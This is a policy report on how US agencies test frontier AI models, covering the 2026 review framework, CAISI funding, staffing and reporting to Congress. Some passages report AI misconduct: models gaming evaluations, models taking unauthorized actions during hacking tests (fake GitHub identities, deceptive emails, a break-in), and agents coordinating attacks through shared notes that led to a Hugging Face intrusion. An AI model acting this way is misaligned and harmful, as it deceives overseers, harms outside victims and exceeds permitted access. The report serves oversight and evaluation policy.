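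The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model. If a developer planned to supply its partners on March 31, officials could start testing on March 1, and the public launch might be weeks after March 31. The time between partner access and public launch lets banks and software companies fix the flaws that the model finds. The order allows "up to" 30 days of testing but sets no minimum, so officials might get only three days. It also doesn't say what happens if the testers find something alarming on day 29. They can ask the developer to wait, but the order doesn't give them the power to require a delay.

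Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The order lists the aims as "secure innovation" and better security for critical infrastructure, but gives no criteria for choosing partners. Early access is valuable to a company that sells security software, so the choice affects competition as well as safety. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what a partner does. Publishing them would cost little and reveal nothing about the classified tests.

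The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centers it already funds, such as MITRE's national security center or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors to catch mistakes in the classified benchmark. Cleared officials would keep the final decision. The centers have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Having them review every model would take up some of the 30 days, though, so they might do better to check the benchmark itself once or twice a year.

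### What is known about the August 2026 framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3, 2026, that the framework for these reviews was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that receive the details.

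The White House still has not published the framework. Protect Democracy sued over it on September 1, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later, the government released 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration has since declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

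What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the August briefings and spoke to reporters, chiefly at Axios.

| Subject | Reported terms | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What either phrase means |
| Timing | Up to 30 days, with models as close to release as possible | Whether testers get a minimum period |
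| Reviewers | Officials from several offices | Who leads, and who settles disagreements |
| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether the government holds a copy of the weights |
| Trusted partners | Early access for some organizations | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limit on employees' access to mean that a company's own staff could make little or no use of the model during the review. If so, a developer would lose up to a month of internal use, and some might hesitate to volunteer. The limit might instead apply to the employees who handle the stored model, which would be an ordinary security measure.

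The framework doesn't help with Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

Allied governments may have lost access to American models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. It is unclear whether the framework is the reason, although Conner lists a possible bar on sharing models with foreign governments as an open question. If there is such a bar, American testers will lose a partner that can check their results.

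### Which models have gone through a review

No agency has published a list of the models it has reviewed under the framework. Protect Democracy's September lawsuit, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), asserts that new frontier models were already "moving through the secret review process". Press reports say officials have reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but don't make clear how many of those reviews followed the August terms.

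The best-documented case, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, came before the framework existed. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and it told them who the partners were. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The government has not said what it tested during the 12-day limited release or what would have led it to refuse the broad launch.

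### How tests can mislead

Thirty days is enough for automated benchmarks but short for tests that involve people. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out. It covered hacking, software, science, mathematics and safeguards, but did not include an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people perform a task. Officials could gain time by testing an earlier version of a model, but the final version may be more capable, and developers reportedly prefer to submit models only once. A practical solution is to run the slow studies on an early version and repeat the quick tests on the final one.

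Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. Low scores do little harm in a ranking where every model is tested under the same conditions, but they matter when an agency compares a score with a fixed threshold. Testers should run each model at two or three token budgets and report whether the score is still rising at the largest one.

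Tests can also overstate a model's abilities if the model exploits flaws in them. It may find a published answer, or satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. The center, now called CAISI, has a post about this problem, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", on its research blog on NIST's site. Final scores alone won't reveal cheating, so testers have to read samples of the model's work, especially its unexpected successes. A plausible average score can contain both errors, because cheating raises scores and weak elicitation lowers them.

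A model can also act against real targets during a hacking test. In July 2026 Britain's institute gave two models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally left Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with internet access during a cyber evaluation, and the model broke into another company's systems. Federal testers also use versions with weaker safeguards, so they need to isolate their test computers from the internet and have someone watch each run live.

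Even a good assessment goes out of date. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release. By August 18, a month later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had rated the model's successor, GLM-5.3, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). The new model was better at hacking, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. An official who relied on the July report to judge the strongest Chinese open model would have been wrong by late summer. Assessments also go out of date, to a lesser degree, whenever a developer updates a model without changing its name. Access agreements should require developers to report significant updates, and testers should rerun a short set of tests on the public version after launch.

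### Models that companies use before release

A review timed to a model's public release misses whatever the model does before then. Developers use their new models internally, often for months, to write code, run experiments and test other systems. During this period, the model already has most of its abilities and may have fewer safeguards than the public version will.

A government test in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At a security conference in August 2026, two OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents working on security tasks in an evaluation of an unreleased model ran into difficulty and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents came to use the notes much like a message board, sharing partial attacks and dividing up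 the work.

The August framework seems to widen the gap by favoring models that are almost ready to launch. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but these don't give the state access to the models. A federal agreement could start the access period when a developer begins regular internal use of a model, and add a second, shorter test before release.

Developers have many experimental versions in use at any time and can't submit them all. Early testing should focus on the few that are both more capable than anything the company has released and widely used by its staff or its agents.

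## Staff, money, computing power and secure data handling

An agency needs its people, computers and storage ready before a developer lends it a model. If the loan is for 30 days, the developer won't extend it while the agency recruits a biologist or waits for approval of a secure computer room. The Commerce Department's testing center, which does much of this work, has a total budget of about $10 million a year.

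### What the work requires

| Task | People | Equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveying companies | Survey analysts, engineers who can check a compute figure, lawyers | Secure database for plans and trade secrets |
| Testing hacking skills | Machine-learning engineers, specialists in attacking software | Isolated test network, AI chips or paid access to the model |
| Testing biology and chemistry | Biologists, chemists, statisticians | Classified rooms for the most sensitive questions and answers |
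| Holding model weights | Security officers, system administrators | Protected servers, access logs |
| Arranging access | Lawyers, staff who deal with developers | Little |

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 more positions for the center and lists them by title. Fourteen are AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists, and two are "senior cyber offense specialists". None is a biologist, a lawyer or a security officer, although part of the money is intended for testing chemical and biological threats. The center can borrow lawyers from the Commerce Department and security staff from NIST. Biologists could come from NIST's biotechnology program, which has 150 positions, but the same budget would cut that program's funding by 35%. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting page from December 2025, does ask for biosecurity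 experts and computational biologists.

Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, but the Federation of American Scientists expects it to cost millions of dollars a year. Running 200 H100 chips all year at $2 an hour each, for example, would cost $3.5 million, more than a third of the center's allocation. Classified work costs more because the chips must be in an approved building on a network cut off from the internet, which an agency can't rent by the hour from an ordinary cloud service.

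The Department of Energy has much more hardware. The President's 2027 budget includes $1.2 billion for AI across the department, some of it for seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to Government Executive (2026). The $1.2 billion is 120 times the center's allocation. The department wants the machines for its own research, but a small share of their time would meet most of the center's needs for unclassified tests on models whose weights it holds.

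### Budgets and headcounts

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for the center, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The same spending deal limited agencies' ability to move money between programs. The center had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Over those three years, it went from no testing agreements to five, and the AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks.

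The administration has requested $27 million for the center for fiscal 2027. NIST's submission lists a base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million, of which $11 million is for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, gives a total of $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The center is the only program that would get an increase under the request, which would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million.

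Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but the government is running on a stopgap spending bill until December 11. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so the center can't yet hire for the new positions.

A separate bill would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The authorized amount is $7 million below the administration's request. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needs.

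The center's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much money, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That implies about $80 million a year for the institute, which said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office said the same year that it employed more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists who enforce the AI Act and don't test models. NIST's budget lists 93 positions for all its AI work and doesn't count the center's staff separately, so the center has fewer than 93.

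The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is much larger, but few of its staff work on anything like an AI survey. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. The bureau used most of its recent increases to enforce export controls after Russia invaded Ukraine and to open an office on technology supply chains. Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) puts the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget at $235 million and its 2027 request at $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarizes a bill that would provide $414.2 million. Most of the new staff would pursue export violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases,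 and 38 engineers to advise on licenses and testify in criminal cases.

| Body | Latest budget | Proposed for fiscal 2027 | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce testing center | $10 million | $27 million (request) | Fewer than 93 |
| British AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Not applicable | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Not applicable | More than 125 in 2025 |
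| BIS (whole bureau) | $235 million | $450 million (request); $414.2 million (Senate committee) | 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024; 1,077 in the 2027 request |

Reviving the AI survey would take a small share of the BIS budget and cost far less than testing models. If 15 companies filed quarterly, as under the 2024 proposal, BIS would receive 60 filings a year. If each filing took one analyst three weeks to read, query and compare with earlier ones, the work would total 180 weeks a year, or about four full-time analysts.

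### How many people $10 million pays for

As an illustration, if an employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, office space and administration, $10 million pays for about 33 people and no computing. Renting the 200 chips from the earlier example would leave enough for about 22 people.

The $300,000 can be checked against NIST's request, which budgets a salary of $143,913 or $169,279 for almost all the technical positions. NIST assumes that recruiting delays will leave a quarter of the positions unfilled in the first year, so the 34 positions provide only 25 full-time years of work. Salaries and benefits come to about $203,000 per full-time year, but they make up less than a third of the $16 million increase. The rest goes to contracts, equipment, utilities and other expenses. The whole increase comes to about $642,000 per full-time year of work.

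| Annual budget | People at $300,000 each | People at $642,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million (current allocation) | 33 | 16 |
| $20 million (House bill) | 67 | 31 |
| $27 million (2027 request) | 90 | 42 |
| $80 million (roughly the British budget) | 267 | 125 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's amendment) | 333 | 156 |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for staff who already have equipment, but it is closer to what a tester needs. It also explains why NIST expects a modest return on the increase. With the extra money, the request sets a target of eight published evaluation reports in 2027, rising to 12 by 2029. Without it, the target is four in 2027, rising to five by 2029.

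### How many reviews run at once

The second estimate, also illustrative, concerns workload. The average number of reviews under way is

N = d × r ÷ t

where d is the number of developers, r is the length of a review in days and t is the number of days between one developer's submissions. If three developers each submit a model every six weeks for a 30-day review, N = 3 × 30 ÷ 42, or about 2.1.

A six-week review may be too slow. Artificial Analysis counted four Google DeepMind model releases in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, or about one every 12 days. The table compares different release rates, assuming each review occupies eight people full time.

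| Scenario | Average reviews under way | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers, each submitting every six weeks | 2.1 | 17 |
| Five developers, each submitting every six weeks | 3.6 | 29 |
| One developer at Google's pace, two every six weeks | 3.9 | 31 |
| Three developers at Google's pace | 7.3 | 59 |

A center with 22 people could barely handle the first scenario, with an average of five left over to assess Chinese models, design new tests, write standards and answer Congress. In the other scenarios, it would have to shorten the reviews. Even in the first, it would sometimes be short of staff. Each developer has a model under review five-sevenths of the time, so if their schedules are unrelated, all three reviews overlap about 36% of the time and need 24 people. Developers often time launches to compete with one another, which would make overlaps more common.

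The agency can reduce its workload by reviewing only the strongest model in a family and running a short set of automated tests on the rest. It could also stagger the reviews, but under a voluntary program a developer that has to wait for a slot may launch its model without a review.

### Three directors in four months

The center has also lacked steady leadership. ABC News reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and later been a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's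 acting director. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

Raman already runs an agency with about 2,700 positions. An acting head can keep existing tests going, but is less likely to sign a multi-year computing contract or reorganize the staff. Turnover also hurts recruitment, since a researcher deciding whether to take a large pay cut will want to know who the boss will be. Developers lend their models partly because they trust particular officials, and each new director has to earn that trust again.

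The center may also lose senior staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that center officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. One of the two officials they would report to directs the White House science office, which has a budget of about $8 million according to the House Science Committee (2026), so that office can't make up for the center's shortages from its own funds. Some supporters of the move hope it will bring the center more money.

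### Why hiring is hard

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised an AI research scientist position at the center paying $120,579 to $195,200. The top figure was that year's pay cap for most federal employees. Based on the Federation of American Scientists' comparison with that cap, new PhDs at AI companies often make about $390,000 and senior researchers at least $976,000. Paying ten senior researchers at that rate would use up the center's entire allocation.

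The position was open only to US citizens, which ruled out many leading AI researchers. NIST also warned applicants that it would consider only the first two pages of a résumé. That limit suits ordinary federal hiring better than a search for someone whose main qualification is a long list of papers or software projects.

A background investigation for a top-secret clearance can take many months, and the new employee usually can't see the classified tests until it ends. If a clearance took eight months, someone hired for two years would spend a third of that time on unclassified work. Agencies can grant interim clearances, though not for the most sensitive material.

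Conflicts of interest are harder to manage because the best candidates work for the companies whose models they would test. A federal criminal statute bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own investments. A researcher with shares in an AI company would have to sell them, stay out of the company's reviews or get a waiver. Officials who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, but shares in a private company may be difficult to sell. Ethics rules also generally keep a new official off matters involving a former employer for a year. If two of a center's four hacking specialists had joined from OpenAI within the past year, only the other two could test OpenAI's models.

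### Ways to get the people

Congress can let an agency hire selected experts without the usual competitive process, and in some cases pay them more. The House bill would let the center hire "critical technical experts" but limits their number. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew that too, saying the right number wasn't clear yet. Drafters could avoid guessing by tying the limit to the number of models the center has to review.

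The White House's 2026 order took a smaller step, giving the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government for limited terms. It has no similar provision for biologists or machine-learning researchers. The order also makes all its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations" and specifies no amount, so agencies have to pay for the benchmark and the reviews from existing funds.

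Agencies can avoid part of the pay problem by borrowing staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, some nonprofits and federally funded research centers can lend employees to an agency and keep paying them. AI companies can't use this law, which limits the supply of experts but also keeps developers from paying the people who review their models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Short tours suit researchers who don't want a government career, but they also mean constant turnover, and someone who expects to return to an AI company in two years has a reason to avoid offending it.

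A federally funded research center, such as the national AI laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, could pay salaries above the federal cap, but only if Congress gave it enough money. The federation's larger example, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has about $130 million a year and roughly 700 staff. That is about $186,000 per person to cover all expenses, which is less than an AI company pays a new PhD. The federation's other argument, that researchers would accept less money for the freedom to publish, may matter more.

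Contractors can start soonest. NIST's request includes about $3 million for research contracts and $2 million for other outside services, more than it would spend on the salaries of the new staff. But few firms can test frontier models, and developers hire the same ones. An agency should ask a contractor which developers it has worked for and bar it from reviewing their models for a period. The agency should also keep enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor's work is poor. Officials must make the final decision on whether a model is covered themselves, because federal rules reserve such judgments for the government.

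NIST also takes guest researchers and works with nonprofits. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a proposal for a foundation that would raise private money for NIST and run fellowships. That could help, but AI companies and their investors are among the most likely donors. The center would have to turn them down or explain why their money didn't influence its tests.

### Protecting what developers hand over

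A testing agency may hold a model's weights, passwords for using the model, the agency's own secret test questions, the test results, and the developer's training and launch plans. Each would do different damage if it leaked.

A leak of model weights would be permanent, and the stolen copy might have weaker safeguards than the public version. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection that carries a billion bits per second would copy it in a little over two hours. If the agency limited all outgoing traffic to ten million bits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff time to notice. The limit would interfere little with testing, because testers need to send out only short results.

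If its test questions leaked, the agency would have to write new ones. An attacker could learn from leaked results which model is best at hacking into a bank, or which weaknesses the developer has yet to fix. The results could also move share prices, so officials who see them need the same trading restrictions as officials who see economic data early.

A competitor could use a survey agency's files to learn when its rivals planned to train and launch models, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to learn where to look for model weights.

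The 2026 order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework. It also includes the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer whose weights leaked therefore couldn't sue over a violation of the order itself and would need a signed agreement. That agreement should limit access and retention, set a deadline for the agency to report a security breach, and specify who pays if one happens.

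Federal law gives company information some protection even without an agreement. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their jobs. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has its own secrecy rule for information that officials compel companies to provide.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts properly classified information, as well as trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do so. Agencies should therefore make that promise in writing when they receive the information.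 Before releasing such commercial records, they must normally notify the company and let it object.

This exemption may not fully cover an agency's own test results, because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. Officials could still withhold parts that reveal the developer's secrets, and could classify results that would help an attacker. But they might have to release an unclassified summary of how well a model did, so an agreement promising a developer total secrecy could go beyond what the law allows. A new statute should specify which results are exempt and for how long. A permanent exemption for everything would be convenient for the agency and the companies, but it would prevent outsiders from ever checking the tests, even after the model was obsolete.

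### Is money or access the tighter limit?

More spending has support from both parties and from the industry. Kratsios said the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", and Obernolte thinks it will need close to $100 million a year. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for his amendment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organized a letter asking for more money for NIST and the center, with signatories ranging from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to the software company Workday. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the center, although this would bring its own models more scrutiny.

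The center's work on Chinese models is good evidence for their view. The center had no trouble getting access to GLM-5.2, but its assessment included no uplift study. These studies are slow and expensive, and a center with a few dozen people can't run many.

The opposing view is that a bigger budget wouldn't give the center the right to see closed models, or to see them earlier. The strongest evidence comes from Britain, where OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold their new models from a much better-funded institute. Hiring more staff also wouldn't let the center test models that developers are still using only internally.

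In the United States, money is probably a tighter limit than access for now, because five leading developers have agreed to share models and the center would struggle to review them all thoroughly at the rate they are released. That could change in a day if one developer withdrew. Money also affects access, because developers are more willing to lend models to testers who keep the weights safe and find things the developers' own staff missed, both of which cost money. New staff take a year or more to recruit and clear, so Congress would do better to fund them now than to wait until it has decided whether to make access compulsory.

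## Reports to the President, Congress and the public, and checks on the agencies

The 2026 order doesn't require anyone to report the results of agencies' model tests to the President or Congress. Lawmakers and the public get those results only if another law requires it, an official chooses to share them, or someone keeps asking for them.

### Which reports were due and which arrived

Biden's 2023 order set many deadlines for reports, mostly to the White House or between departments. The table lists the main reports on dangerous capabilities, along with duties that presidents and Congress have added since. NSM-25 is Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

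| Subject of the report | Required by | Recipient | Due | Delivered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks of AI in each critical infrastructure sector | 2023 order | Secretary of Homeland Security | January 2024, then yearly | First round only; Trump revoked the order as the second came due |
| Misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction | 2023 order | President | April 27, 2024 | Yes; public that June |
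| Trials of AI for finding flaws in government software | 2023 order | National security adviser | July 26, 2024 | Yes |
| Models with widely available weights | 2023 order | President | July 26, 2024 | Yes; public on July 30 |
| AI and biosecurity, by the National Academies | 2023 order | Secretary of Defense and White House officials | No fixed date | Yes, in March 2025, after the revocation |
| Results of the testing center's work on frontier models | NSM-25 | President | July 21, 2025, then yearly | None known publicly |
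| Findings of the AI Futures Steering Committee | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Congressional defense committees and the public | January 31, 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI's risks and opportunities, by the Super Intelligence Force | Trump's instructions | President | About February 12, 2027 | Not yet due |

In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due by then under the 2023 order on schedule. But their reports dealt with types of risk and included little about what particular models could do.

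NSM-25 came closer to requiring a true monitoring report. It told the AI Safety Institute to send the President a report at least once a year summarizing its assessments of frontier models, whether it thought any problems needed fixing, whether the fixes had worked, and how good its testing methods were. The Energy Department had to submit a similar report on nuclear and radiological risks. The first reports were due six months into Trump's term. They would have gone privately through the national security adviser, so they may exist without the public knowing. The second round would have been due in July 2026, but Trump rescinded the memorandum that June. A new order could reuse the reporting clause almost unchanged and add Congress as a recipient.

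### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The most ambitious reporting duty now in force is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act. It requires the Secretary of Defense to form a committee on AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The law doesn't define AGI, but Lawfare says the term commonly means AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking.

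The committee has six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing these systems in the Defense Department.
2. Analyze where AI models and related technologies are heading, over several time horizons, and which of them could make AGI possible. The list includes frontier models, agents, new chip designs and infrastructure.
3. Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
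4. Analyze how putting advanced AI into the department's networks would affect operations.
5. Develop a strategy that covers guardrails, people's ability to override AI, the resources required and measurable goals.
6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it.

The second and third tasks are the monitoring ones. The others mostly concern the department's own use of AI.

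The department's deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The law also names the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget; and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department, which could include the NSA. The Commerce Department's testing center has no seat, although it has more experience testing frontier models than anyone on the list. The law does not give the committee power to demand information from developers.

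The Secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send its findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

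Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Its members are already very busy, so they may delegate the work to subordinates who write a report that satisfies the law but puts off the difficult disagreements. As of June 30, three months after the deadline, no public document showed whether the committee existed or had met. The department didn't have to announce either, so the lack of documents doesn't prove that it missed the deadline.

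In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the department for a staff briefing within 60 days on its plans for the committee. Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained attention from even one or two members of Congress could keep the work going, especially in the 11 months after the report, when the committee will still exist but won't be required to report to anyone.

The law's wording also makes the forecasts hard to check. The standard of "more advanced than any existing" systems keeps changing, because a model stops meeting it once someone has built it. If the January report forecasts AGI by a certain year without defining AGI, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right. The committee could fix this by naming the test results or abilities that would count.

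### Related duties in defense and intelligence law

Section 1533 of the same defense act creates a Pentagon team to assess the AI models that the department uses. The team must finish its assessment framework by June 1, 2027, and assess major systems by January 1, 2028. By then, developers will have replaced most of today's models. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it isn't a research system. A very capable hacking model used by 20 specialists could therefore go unassessed.

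Section 1533 requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of reaching each major milestone, starting with the creation of the team, which was due by June 1, 2026. This requirement is worth copying, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest the Steering Committee would have benefited from it too.

Congress passed the fiscal 2026 intelligence authorization act as part of the same law. According to Lawfare, section 6601 of the act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments. The guidance may help developers protect their models, but the section doesn't require reports on what the models can do.

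According to a July 2026 summary by Basumallik and colleagues, the House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense bill include provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. The provisions on adversaries' capabilities come closest to monitoring, but they would give Congress little information about American models.

Outside these statutes, Trump has commissioned a report on AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to ABC News. The public should be able to read most of what the council sends him, because it is a federal advisory committee and the law generally opens such committees' reports to inspection, except for material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act.

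### How a reporting duty fails

Agencies seldom face penalties for late reports. Congress sometimes withholds money, such as part of an office's travel budget, until a report arrives, but section 1535 has no such clause, so the defense committees would have to notice a missed deadline and complain.

Other reports arrive on time but go unread. Congress requires thousands of reports, and a committee with two or three technology specialists can't study them all. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of 2022 helps a little by requiring agencies to send most of these reports to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online. Outside experts can then read reports that staff have skipped, and an auditor can quickly check whether a report exists.

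A report can also arrive on time and be read carefully but lack a baseline, so readers can't tell whether anything has changed. The first infrastructure assessments under the 2023 order lacked one. A December 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that none had fully evaluated risk, which means estimating both how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Without those estimates, Homeland Security couldn't rank the risks or see a year later whether they had grown. The agencies had only 90 days, and GAO attributed much of the problem to incomplete instructions from Homeland Security.

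### What a useful report contains

Congressional committees need reports with specific test results. They couldn't act on a statement that AI models were getting much better at cyberattacks, though it would probably be true. Suppose instead that a January 2028 report said the best open-weight model had risen from 21% in mid-2026 to 57% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 Chrome flaws. The 57% is hypothetical, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored that in CAISI's 2026 tests, when Anthropic was restricting who could use the model. A committee would learn that an ability once limited to selected organizations was now available to anyone with enough computing power, and could ask whether hospitals and utilities had fixed their systems.

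Every report has to include the same measure so that readers can track progress from year to year. When testers replace a benchmark because models have mastered it, they should run the same models on the old and new versions at least once, so readers can connect the two sets of scores. The report should also list the models that the agency asked to test and didn't get. Otherwise, a year in which developers withheld their strongest models could look like a year of slow progress.

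One named official should sign the report, and someone with the power to act should receive it. Section 1535 does well on both counts. But a yearly report is too slow for sudden changes. Another part of the defense act, section 1061, requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its review policy for autonomous weapons, in an unclassified letter that gives the reasons. A similar letter could follow whenever testers find that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, or when a developer refuses to give them a model.

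### The halt in publication

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, instructed the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies.

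Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was among the first to object. On June 26, Budd (2026) wrote to ask Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in testing but argued that public findings help outside researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

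Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick more questions on August 13. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for blocking the center's reports, for the departures of its two previous directors, and for removing documents about its testing agreements. He also complained that the center's latest evaluations reportedly left out propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the center to study this subject and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked for answers by September 1. One member of the minority can't compel a reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

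NIST's list of the center's publications shows three assessments released after the June instruction, covering GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so ABC News's November statement that the center had stopped publishing its research was too broad. The center produced the second assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with the British institute. It has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. On November 24 it released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the help that models give people.

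All three of those assessments cover Chinese models. The center's last detailed public reports on American models appear to date from late 2024, and since then it has included American models mainly for comparison. So the June instruction can't explain the whole gap, which began about 18 months earlier. Members of Congress should ask about that period too.

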